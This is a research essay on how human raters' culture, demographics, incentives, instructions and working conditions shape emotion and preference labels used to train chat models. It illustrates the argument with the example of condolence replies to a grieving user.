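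Dai and colleagues tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The most accurate model matched the majority label on 47% of the text scenes on average. The models generally chose high-arousal emotions too often. On the text scenes, GPT-4o gave pleasant, high-arousal answers 14.2 percentage points more often than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unpleasant, high-arousal answers 10.6 points more often.

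This lean toward high-arousal emotions depends partly on how Dai and colleagues classified them. They put embarrassment in the low-arousal group, although a person who is blushing and wants to leave the room is not calm. Embarrassment is one of the most common labels, so a model that answered "fear" where people chose "embarrassment" could seem to favor high-arousal emotions much more than it did. The results are still a reason to check arousal separately, because a model can correctly judge how pleasant a situation is but misjudge its intensity.

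### Where the differences are large and where they are small

People in different countries agree most about whether something is broadly pleasant or unpleasant. A company could probably use raters from one country to reject a reply that mocked a bereaved user, and few users elsewhere would object. The same raters would be less reliable at judging how intense a condolence should be. Judgments of arousal differ more between countries, although some of this disagreement may come from people understanding the question differently. Beliefs about which feelings are proper also differ considerably, and the differences don't split simply between East and West.

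The largest differences appear in particular subjects and situations, and an average over hundreds of items can hide them. Erotic pictures and mourning are two examples. In 2014 Birgit Koopmann-Holm and Jeanne Tsai compared American and German sympathy cards and found that the American cards had less negative and more positive content. They also asked people to imagine that an acquaintance's father had died. Germans felt more comfortable than Americans focusing on the negative in their response, partly because they had less desire to avoid negative feelings.

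Americans and Germans presumably agree that a father's death is terrible, and they would rate the word "death" similarly. But they differ on how much of the sadness a kind message should mention. A model trained on ratings from only one of the two countries could therefore learn a style of condolence that many people in the other would find evasive or gloomy.

Most of these comparisons involve East Asia, North America or Western Europe, and many of the participants were students. The main cultural comparisons in Tsai's meta-analysis are between European Americans, East Asian Americans and East Asians. They therefore provide little evidence about the ideal affect of people in India, where all the GoEmotions raters came from.

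## How much demographics explain raters' disagreements

A company can avoid some of the problems of GoEmotions by hiring raters who live where its users live. It must then decide whether to balance them by age, gender, ethnicity and politics too. Research on this seems contradictory, partly because it mixes up whether groups differ on average with whether knowing a person's group helps predict how that person will judge a text. Groups often do differ slightly on average, but knowing a person's group improves the prediction very little.

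### Average differences between groups

For *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (2022), Ding, You and colleagues recruited 1,034 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. The raters judged how positive or negative speakers were in 500 short YouTube clips, on a scale from −3 to 3. Each person rated 30 samples, some full clips and others only the words, sound or picture. Ding and colleagues kept the ratings from the 886 people who finished properly.

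Ratings rose by 0.0045 points for each year of a rater's age, so a 65-year-old would score the same clip about 0.18 points higher than a 25-year-old. The gap between genders was 0.066 points. Both effects are statistically significant but tiny on a seven-point scale. The raters were judging the speaker's attitude, not their own reaction, and groups may differ more on questions of taste.

Even so, when Ding and colleagues used the ratings to test how well existing systems tell positive clips from negative ones, the measured accuracy changed by more than 4.5 percentage points depending on which group's labels counted as correct. That was more than the improvement most recent papers had reported for their new methods.

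*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes a larger dataset, POPQUORN, with 45,000 judgments by 1,484 people recruited to match the American population by sex, age and race. In two of its four tasks, raters scored emails for politeness and Reddit comments for offensiveness, both from 1 to 5. The table gives the average difference between groups rating the same text, after adjusting for the other characteristics.

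| Groups compared | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.04 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Black raters compared with White raters | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| Ages 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Graduate degree compared with high school | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |

Gender made almost no difference, while age and race mattered more. Older raters found the same email more polite and the same comment more offensive than younger raters did, so they weren't simply more lenient or harsher overall.

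Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters with the comments' original offensiveness scores. White raters' averages correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' averages at only about 0.4. They suggest that the original scores largely reflect the views of White raters. But in a representative American pool, each comment gets roughly five White raters and one Black rater, and one person's score is much noisier than an average of five. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.29, the Krippendorff's alpha for this task, using one rater instead of five would by itself lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.43. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whose views the original scores represent.

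### Personal baselines

People vary widely in how easily they are offended. Each rater in POPQUORN's offensiveness task scored about 50 comments, and the analysis by Pei and Jurgens did not allow for these personal baselines. It treated 50 scores from one easily offended person almost as if they came from 50 people. If personal baselines account for just 10% of the variation left after allowing for the comment, the margins of error for group differences should be about 2.4 times as wide.

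Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness scores with a separate baseline for each rater and a statistical method that pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero. No difference between demographic groups remained on its own. Of the seven effects that did remain, five came from properties of the text, such as the number of negative words.

The other two effects combined a property of the rater with a property of the text. Hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters', and men and women responded differently to comments that named particular people. In a separate hate speech dataset, scores fell with age among conservatives and rose with age among liberals. An analysis of age alone could miss this because the two trends partly cancel out.

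But such patterns don't always carry over to new raters. Maurer and colleagues randomly split another dataset's 4,309 raters into two groups with similar demographics. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both groups, even though everyone followed the same instructions.

### The share of variation that groups explain

A real difference between groups can still account for little of the disagreement among raters. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in ratings came from the text and how much from raters' recorded characteristics. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share that those characteristics explain once differences between texts are set aside.

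| Judgment | Explained by the text | Explained by raters' characteristics | Explained by neither | Share of disagreement about the same text that characteristics explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 44.0% | 1.4% | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 29.0% | 2.9% | 68.1% | 4.1% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 29.3% | 3.6% | 67.1% | 5.1% |

For the sentiment task, the characteristics included some attitudes as well as demographics. Across all ten datasets of this kind, the recorded characteristics never explained more than 10.6% of the total variation. Similar information about American voters, including their attitudes, explained 72% of the variation in how they voted for president in 2012. Demographics and attitudes can therefore explain much of the variation in some choices, but they explain little of the variation in how people rate the tone of an email.

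Hu and Collier call their method a weak baseline because it adds up the effects of separate characteristics and ignores combinations such as age with politics. A better model might explain more. The large share that neither the text nor the characteristics explain includes guesses, slips and changes of mood as well as personal taste. Only repeat ratings could separate these from settled preferences.

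Raters' demographics can explain a small share of the variation in labels and still make a large difference on borderline texts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels for sexism. It also reports that the odds of a Black rater calling a given tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White rater. If White raters were evenly split on a tweet, 85% of otherwise similar Black raters would call it sexist. The same odds ratio would change hardly any labels on a tweet that nearly everyone found sexist or nearly everyone found harmless.

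### Predicting a rater from a profile

If combinations of characteristics were informative, a language model trained on enough ratings should be able to learn them. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this with 147,648 ratings by 2,614 Americans. The ratings covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict each person's rating from one of four inputs:

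- the text alone
- the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text with an identification number for the rater
- the text with both the number and the demographics

When the model predicted known raters' scores for new texts, demographics improved its predictions a little. Each rater's identification number, which let the model learn how that person rates, improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone.

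An identification number could not help the model predict ratings from people who were not in its training data. Demographics should have helped with these people if the model had learned how, say, older women rate emails, but the gain over the text alone was negligible.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain why demographics had seemed useful for known raters. Some people had a combination of age, gender, race and education that nobody else in the test shared, so the combination worked as a second identification number. Demographics helped most for these people and gave no consistent gain for raters with common profiles.

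This is a serious problem for any plan to personalise a chatbot by demographic group. Perspectivists need something that links a new user to the raters they have modelled, and age, gender, race and education do so very weakly. But the experiment covered only American raters and relied mainly on one fairly small model. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that the model may have failed to learn demographic patterns because the patterns are small.

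Another approach is to tell a model about a person and ask how that person would rate a text. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available characteristics with five open models. Agreement with the human ratings was usually highest with one to three characteristics and never highest with all of them.

The benefit of giving models demographic information varied widely by task. For politeness, four of the five models agreed best with people when they received none. Adding race lowered one model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For sentiment, three models improved modestly and two did not improve. On an emotion task, adding age raised one model's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, but every demographic description made two other models worse. The emotion task used people's accounts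 of their own experiences, so the demographics described the writer rather than an outside rater.

The finding that short profiles work best may be partly luck. Eight characteristics can form 28 pairs and 56 trios but only one full profile, so some pair or trio is more likely to score highest by chance. The harm from full profiles is less likely to be luck, since Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that they often reduced agreement significantly below what the model achieved with no profile. They also found that the characteristics that most influenced human ratings were not reliably the ones that helped a model. The models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and much stronger ones may use such information better.

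### How individual raters differ

A rater's identification number is useful because raters have lasting habits, but those habits are not necessarily feelings. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) separated several patterns that an ordinary agreement score combines. Their three datasets were 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* labelled by three research assistants, 5,655 English texts rated for six emotions, and GoEmotions.

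Some disagreement comes from overlapping categories. Two of the Hemingway readers chose the same first emotion for 42% of passages, but they shared at least one emotion for 62%. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. Both labels can fit a hostile scene, so these readers may have understood it in much the same way.

Raters also differ in how freely they use labels. Öhman and colleagues compared each GoEmotions rater with others who had judged the same comments. Most chose close to the average number of emotions, but one chose almost two more per comment than the others. Even after accounting for how many labels each rater tended to use, raters distinguished between emotions differently. For example, some often marked sadness and grief together, while others kept them apart. All the GoEmotions raters came from India, so nationality can't explain these differences.

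Missing answers can also look like disagreement. The third Hemingway reader labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, this reader's agreement with one of the others was 0.08 across the whole book and 0.39 on those 184 passages. A blank may mean that the reader saw no emotion, couldn't decide or never did the work. The other two readers also agreed more on the 184 passages, which were easier. The 0.39 therefore can't be used as a corrected figure for the whole book.

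In the second dataset, raters scored each emotion's intensity from 0 to 3, so Öhman and colleagues could separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about how strong it was. Disagreement about presence was about twice as high for fear as for anger, while disagreement about strength was similar for all six emotions.

These patterns suggest caution about what Orlikowski and colleagues' models learned from identification numbers. A model can predict a rater's answers well by learning that the rater avoids the ends of the scale or tends to tick several boxes, but neither habit shows which condolence the rater would want to receive. Asking raters to compare two replies removes the effect of some habits, such as giving everything high marks, but not all, since people also differ in how readily they call a tie.

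### Age and preferences between chat models

Most of the ratings so far concern emails, tweets and comments. The HUMAINE project is closer to preference training because people talked with chat models and then chose between them. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities, such as communication style.

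They then compared each model's rank within a group with its rank among everyone. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth. Older people also called ties more often on the overall question, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

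A change of rank can make a small difference look large. If several models' win rates are one percentage point apart, a change of three points moves a model three places. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart statistically. Participants chose their own topics, so age groups may have ranked models differently because they asked about different things. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to participants selected by demographics and so has an interest in finding that demographics matter.

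The results also provide little evidence about feelings. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and only 10.5% sought personal advice. Petrova and colleagues list empathy among the qualities their five questions may have missed. They also did not study gender. Small groups remain hard to measure even in a dataset of this size. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a later version with 174,000 votes. Its analysis of 15 models includes an ethnic group with 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each possible pair of models.

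### Empathy and replies to dilemmas

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025), a study of personal dilemmas, comes closest to the case of the grieving user. It analysed more than 1,300 comparisons of replies from nine chat models to 100 difficult situations, such as a relative asking for money when you are short of it yourself. The raters gave their age, gender, country, education and use of AI, and completed a questionnaire on cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings).

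Wang and colleagues split the raters at the median into high-empathy and low-empathy halves and ranked the models separately for each half. Meta's Llama-3-70B was always in the top two among high-empathy raters, although it came fifth overall. Low-empathy raters put Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B first or second. Raters called Llama-3-70B emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations and Qwen1.5-110B in 58%.

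Model rankings also differed by type of empathy, which a single empathy score would not show. Raters with low cognitive empathy placed Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B among their top three models, while those with low affective empathy placed both near the bottom.

The most empathetic raters liked Llama-3-70B, which used fewer emotion words than any other model in the study, so they did not simply prefer emotional vocabulary. In the example that Wang and colleagues examine, the model devotes nearly half of its reply to acknowledging the person's feelings before it gives advice. Software that counts emotion words could therefore rate this model as cold. High-empathy raters might also prefer the short condolence to the effusive one, but the study did not test that.

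A council of 20 language models had also judged the replies and ranked Qwen1.5-110B first, while people ranked Claude 3 Opus first. Low-empathy raters also liked Qwen1.5-110B, which is a reason to check an AI judge of emotional tone against different kinds of people.

The comparison between countries is much weaker. The study had 181 raters from the United Kingdom and only 26 from the United States, and Qwen1.5-110B's rank differed by up to seven places between the two groups. Wang and colleagues ranked models by comparing each with the same reference model. If the comparisons were spread evenly, the American raters supplied about 20 for each model, which gives a margin of error of around 22 percentage points on a win rate. A sample that small could easily produce differences in rank by chance.

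The paper also contradicts itself about which country's raters were more empathetic. Its table gives the Americans higher averages on both types of empathy, 3.11 and 3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.89 and 2.94 for the British. The accompanying text matches the table, but a later passage describes the British as more empathetic and uses this to explain why they ranked Llama-3-70B higher. If the table is right, that explanation fails, because the less empathetic group gave the higher ranking to the model that empathetic individuals liked.

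The gender comparison has a firmer basis, with 113 women and 93 men. Women scored 0.13 points higher on cognitive empathy and 0.21 points higher on affective empathy, or roughly 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. Even with the larger gap, the two groups' scores would overlap by about 84%, so a company that wanted more empathetic raters would do better to select them by questionnaire than by gender.

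### How a small group difference can tip a close choice

The evidence that groups differ is compatible with the evidence that they explain very little. Suppose that liking for effusive condolences follows a normal curve with the same spread in two equally large groups, and that the groups' averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2}\right), \qquad \text{share of variance explained} = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4}$$

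where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If $d$ is 0.2, the two curves overlap by 92% and group membership explains about 1% of the variance. A randomly chosen member of the keener group likes effusive messages more than a randomly chosen member of the other group only 56% of the time.

If everyone chose between the two replies to the grieving user, and the choice were as close as possible, about 54% of group A, the keener group, would pick the effusive reply, compared with about 46% of group B. Guessing a person's choice from their group would be right about 54% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. This is why demographics did so little to help predict new raters' judgments in the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues.

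A company that trains a model on the pooled choices gets a very different result. The table assumes that the starting model gives each reply half the time and uses the two ends of the usual range for the penalty strength $\beta$.

| Pool (A/B) | Choices for the effusive reply | Effusive replies after training, β = 0.1 | Same, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 51.6% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 50/50 | 50.0% | 50% | 50% |
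| 30/70 | 48.4% | 35% | 0.2% |

The groups are almost indistinguishable, yet the mix of raters determines which reply the model usually gives. In the earlier example, 80% of one group and 30% of the other chose the effusive reply, which put the groups about 1.4 standard deviations apart. Most demographic groups within a country are probably much closer than that, but training can amplify even a small preference for one reply.

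This happens only when the choice is close. If about 80% of people prefer one reply, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations means roughly 83% of one group and 77% of the other choose it, so the same reply wins in any mix of the two groups. A company therefore has little reason to worry about the balance of its raters when one reply is rude, and more reason when both are kind but differ in intensity. Real reward models are also imprecise, so other errors could easily reverse a lead of only 3.2 points.

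A study needs about 390 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations. The offensiveness task in POPQUORN had 262 raters in total, and the dilemma study had 26 Americans. Finding no significant difference in samples of that size doesn't show that groups differ too little to affect training.

Correcting a known imbalance takes less work than modelling every rater. If users are evenly divided between the two groups but the pool is 70/30, engineers can give each label from group A a weight of 5/7 and each label from group B a weight of 5/3. The weighted labels then split 50–50, as users' own labels would, but the data are only about as precise as a sample 16% smaller. Petrova and colleagues used census figures in a similar way to adjust their overall ranking.

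Weighting corrects the average but gives the model no information about which user wants which reply. It also assumes that raters resemble the other members of their group. Ding and colleagues found that older people were slower to take up the study's rating task, and the few who do such work online may judge a condolence differently from others their age.

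## How hiring, pay, instructions and strain shape the labels

Weighting can correct for raters' ages and nationalities, but not for how a company chose them from the applicants, what it told them to look for, or how it paid them. Two people with identical tastes may give opposite labels if one earns a bonus for matching the majority and the other earns a flat hourly rate.

### Published rater pools

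The most detailed accounts of raters date from 2022 to 2024. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the people who rated replies for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Anthropic describes its early raters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and a "red team", people who try to provoke harmful replies, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Kirk and colleagues explain how they recruited the participants in PRISM.

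| Project | Raters | How researchers found or chose them | Known make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Tests, including agreement with researchers | Of 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American |
| Anthropic's assistant | US workers, mostly from Mechanical Turk | Spot-checks of their writing | About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data |
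| Anthropic's red team | 324 US workers | Mainly Mechanical Turk | 79% White; 66% with a college degree, twice the national share |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | National quotas, plus census-matched samples for the US and UK | Skewed towards White, Western and educated people; English speakers only |

The InstructGPT percentages represent about four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis and three Americans, and roughly half the team did not answer the survey. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, so they were less likely than older users to have lost a parent. In an OpenAI project two years earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the raters were more likely to be White and American, so the nationality of a company's raters can evidently change a good deal between projects.

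A few people can also dominate a large dataset. If 20 raters share 80% of the labels equally, the data represent people's tastes no better than equal contributions from about 31 people would, however many labels each rater gives. Suppose people's chances of choosing the effusive condolence have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The average for a pool of 31 would typically differ from the population average by about 5 points, enough to turn 47% support into a majority.

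PRISM avoids this by limiting each person's contribution. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most active online workers would not fill most of the places. They paid participants £9 an hour and gave them no guidelines on what makes a reply good. But they told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. PRISM therefore provides little evidence on whether people want longer replies, such as several paragraphs of condolence.

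### What companies no longer disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Nearly all the information about raters came from the earliest releases. OpenAI published nothing further about hiring after InstructGPT. In later documents, Anthropic says only that several outside platforms manage its data workers. Google said it considered gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects, but didn't specify whether these included preference labels. Chalkidis found nothing about the raters for Alibaba's Qwen models.

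Secrecy is one possible reason, and Chalkidis also points to a shift of attention towards reasoning and the growing use of AI-generated labels. In some recent documents, companies don't even disclose whether they used human preferences. An outsider usually can't find out how many people judged a current model's tone, where they live, what they earn or how many of their labels the company discarded.

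Academic papers describe their raters better, but still incompletely. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. For 90% of the tasks, the papers explained how researchers recruited raters. They covered raters' training for only 19%, described raters' command of the language for 24% and included the guidelines for 34%. Papers on subjective matters such as sentiment and hate speech were no more complete overall. Researchers may have attended to details they didn't report, but without those details readers can't judge whose reactions the labels record.

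*Humans in the machine* (2026), from the news outlet bianet, describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job advertisements, the best-paying platform typically offered US residents 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work in early December 2026. Workers may earn less than the advertised rates once they count unpaid waiting and training.

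### Screening for agreement

OpenAI tested whether applicants for the InstructGPT labeling team agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, so to score well, applicants had to share the researchers' sense of what upsets people. The researchers also compared the applicants' rankings of replies with their own, scored the answers applicants wrote to sensitive messages, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

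The researchers looked for applicants who agreed with them about 75% of the time, though they did not apply the cutoff strictly. If 30% of a ranking test depended on tone, an applicant who agreed with the researchers on 85% of the other comparisons but only 40% of those about tone would score 71.5% and might be rejected. An equally careful applicant who shared the researchers' taste would score 85%. The standard was demanding, because in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries the researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

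Screening may have mattered less in practice. OpenAI also hired raters from the same suppliers without testing them. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team, and also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. But most of the tasks were practical, such as writing and answering questions, so the results are weak evidence of how screening affects judgments about condolences.

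Anthropic kept raters who wrote well and had varied conversations with the model, without screening them for agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. This leaves more room for raters' own feelings, although choosing people by their writing probably favours the well educated. The researchers also dropped every comparison where the rater expressed only the weakest preference. This removes many guesses, but it may also remove pairs of kind replies that differ only in intensity.

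Later surveys of the field tend to treat agreement as a mark of quality. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes selecting "super raters" for performance such as high agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes keeping only the raters who agree closely with experts. Testing the finished model on the same raters would not expose a bias they share. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already called such testing "perilous", because it shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those raters.

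Whether any of this is a mistake depends on what raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, raters who provide evidence about facts or public opinion, and raters who have some authority to decide on the public's behalf. Testing people against the researchers' answers makes sense for the first group, but much less sense if the company wants to know what a varied public prefers. Coyne recommends splitting the work into separate dimensions. For example, a company could check raters' answers about accuracy against known facts and leave tone to a representative sample, without penalising anyone for an unusual answer.

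### Paying people to match others

Suppose a rater finds a condolence warm but expects 70% of other raters to call it cold. A flat hourly wage gives the rater no financial reason to hide this opinion. The table shows how a bonus for matching someone else's label changes that.

| The bonus depends on matching | Chance of earning it with "warm" | Chance of earning it with "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater, chosen at random | 30% | 70% |
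| The majority of five other raters | 16% | 84% |
| A researcher who finds the reply warm | 100% | 0% |
| A researcher who finds the reply cold | 0% | 100% |

Raters in the minority lose more by answering honestly when the company compares them with a larger group. If they all respond by giving the majority's answer, a pool split 70–30 in favor of "cold" will report "cold" unanimously. Munir and colleagues warn that raters in insecure jobs may also seem to agree when they don't. Raters without an opinion have even less to lose by guessing what others will choose, and the inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggest there may be many of them.

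Gold questions, like those Mohammad used to screen raters for the second NRC lexicon, have answers that researchers fixed in advance, so raters are checked against the researchers' judgment rather than the majority's. These questions work well when one reply merely repeats the user's message, since any attentive person should reject it. But attentive people can disagree about which reply is warmer, and a gold question about warmth penalizes those who disagree with the researchers. Raters usually can't tell which items are tests, so their safest policy is to apply the researchers' taste to everything.

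Having work rejected can be a stronger threat than losing a bonus. On Mechanical Turk, a client can refuse to pay for a finished task, and each refusal lowers the worker's approval rate, which other clients use to screen workers. Suppose a comparison pays 10 cents and each unusual answer adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing access to $500 of future work. The expected loss from an unusual answer is 50 cents, five times what the task pays.

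Economists and computer scientists have tried to design fairer payments for questions that have no known answer, an approach called peer prediction. In a scheme that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, raters earn points for agreeing with a peer about the same item and lose points for the agreement expected between answers to different items. If other raters call 80% of all replies cold but only 70% call this one cold, answering "warm" earns $0.30 - 0.20 = 0.10$ points on average, and answering "cold" loses 0.10. A rater who finds this reply warm therefore gains by saying so, even though most raters call it cold, because "warm" is a more common answer here than usual.

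But if the others call only 60% of all replies cold, the signs reverse and the rater does better by lying. The scheme relies on a person's own reaction being a clue to how others will react. That assumption is reasonable for someone who notices a detail others may also notice, but not for someone who knows that their taste in condolences is rare. Drazen Prelec's 2004 "Bayesian truth serum", which rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted, has a similar weakness.

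Companies have not disclosed how often they tie preference raters' pay to agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how much these incentives distort the labels. Even a flat rate per task has some effect, because it rewards the skimming that de Langis and colleagues observed. At 50 cents a comparison, a rater who reads both replies in two minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who reads only the openings in one minute earns $30. Anthropic's researchers found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers, whom they paid per task, were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

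### Instructions and the people who follow them

Instructions may also replace a rater's reaction with a rule. In its guidelines for the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI asked for kindness, respect and consideration, and counted overly long or rambling answers as less helpful. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the reply they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". Raters still used their own preferences, but for a customer service setting, where the feeling rules differ from those between friends. The effusive condolence might lose for being too long or too intimate for that setting, even if the rater would have welcomed it from a neighbour.

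The priorities given to labellers can also change. OpenAI told the same team to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Engineers may also apply their own taste afterwards. Chalkidis reports that Meta removed examples with many emojis or excessive apologies while preparing data for Llama 3, although it is unclear from Meta's documents whether this affected the preference labels.

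Coyne gives examples of how a question's wording assigns raters a role. Raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" have to think like the employer, while those asked whether most people would find a reply offensive have to predict public opinion. Raters asked whether the system should be able to produce the reply at all have more of a say in the decision. A company comparing condolence replies could ask raters which one suits its brand, which one most mourners would prefer, or which one they would want themselves, and the same raters might pick a different reply each time.

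In a study published in 2022, Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada examined outsourced data work in Venezuela and Argentina using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews. They found that the instructions reflected the client's worldview, and that workers who depended on the income had strong reasons to obey even when they disagreed. Most of that work was not preference rating, but the chain of command is similar in preference rating. A Google rater told The Guardian that the job was to choose the reply that best fitted the guidelines (article reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). A label from that rater records an interpretation of Google's rules and may not record a feeling.

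Futurism describes a leaked set of guidelines from Surge AI, last updated in July 2024, that covers medical advice, sexual content, hate speech and violence. These topics concern safety more than warmth, but contractors still have to distinguish a refusal from a cold reply.

Raters may also receive too little guidance. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides, describes the common practice of sending raters a PDF, taking no questions and starting production immediately. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation criteria, time pressure and inadequate training among the complaints of US data workers. The union campaigns for these workers, so its report is not neutral. By contrast, OpenAI's researchers answered questions from the InstructGPT labelers in a shared chat room. In an anonymous survey, 17 of the 19 labelers who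 responded called the pay fair and 18 enjoyed the work.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article in Chinese, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who worked for Mercor, a data company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Katya liked the first project and its pay, but Mercor cancelled it within days and without warning. The next project was scoring a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of them apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English, and one criterion was whether the tone was appropriate.

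The training session for that project began 45 minutes after the offer, on a Sunday evening. Katya accepted because the previous job had disappeared so suddenly, and worked until unable to stay awake. Katya was tired and worried about rent while scoring conversations from people whose ideas of politeness might have been different. The dataset may not record that difference or the conditions under which Katya worked. One worker's account can't show how common these conditions are, but AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* also describes wages at the bare minimum. It draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors, nearly all of whom helped train language models.

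### Raters who use chatbots

A rater in a hurry can ask a chatbot which reply is better. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (September 2026) reported that several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI tools. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit their work for AI use. Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026) also describes the practice, and both articles draw on the same reporting by the news site 404 Media. Neither establishes what share of preference labels comes from chatbots.

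Even a modest share of labels from raters who let a chatbot decide could change which reply wins. Suppose that honest raters choose the effusive condolence 45% of the time, but a fifth of all labels come from raters who use a chatbot, which picks the effusive one 90% of the time. The effusive reply then gets $0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ of the choices. Agreement checks would make this worse. Two raters who use the chatbot would agree 82% of the time and two honest raters only about 51%, so the chatbot users would look like better workers. An auditor may recognise a chatbot's style in a written explanation, but not in a click on A or B.

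### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions may change what raters themselves want from a reply. They hypothesize that people under sustained strain come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and delay advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity". The effusive condolence has several of these features.

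The hypothesis draws on affect as information, the theory that people use their current feelings as evidence when they judge something. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people reported less satisfaction with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones. The difference disappeared when an interviewer first drew their attention to the weather, presumably because they then stopped treating their gloom as evidence about their lives. The size of such effects is disputed. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable link between daily weather and life satisfaction among more than a million Americans.

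A rater's bad mood can change a preference label only if it favours one kind of condolence over the other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw a reason for this from attachment theory, which holds that people in distress seek closeness and safety. A rater who has spent the morning reading about abuse might therefore find advice premature and reassurance welcome. Arousal may also matter. In a 2001 experiment by Gerald Gorn and colleagues, highly aroused people judged pleasant advertisements more favourably and unpleasant ones less favourably. An agitated rater might similarly like or dislike effusive replies more strongly.

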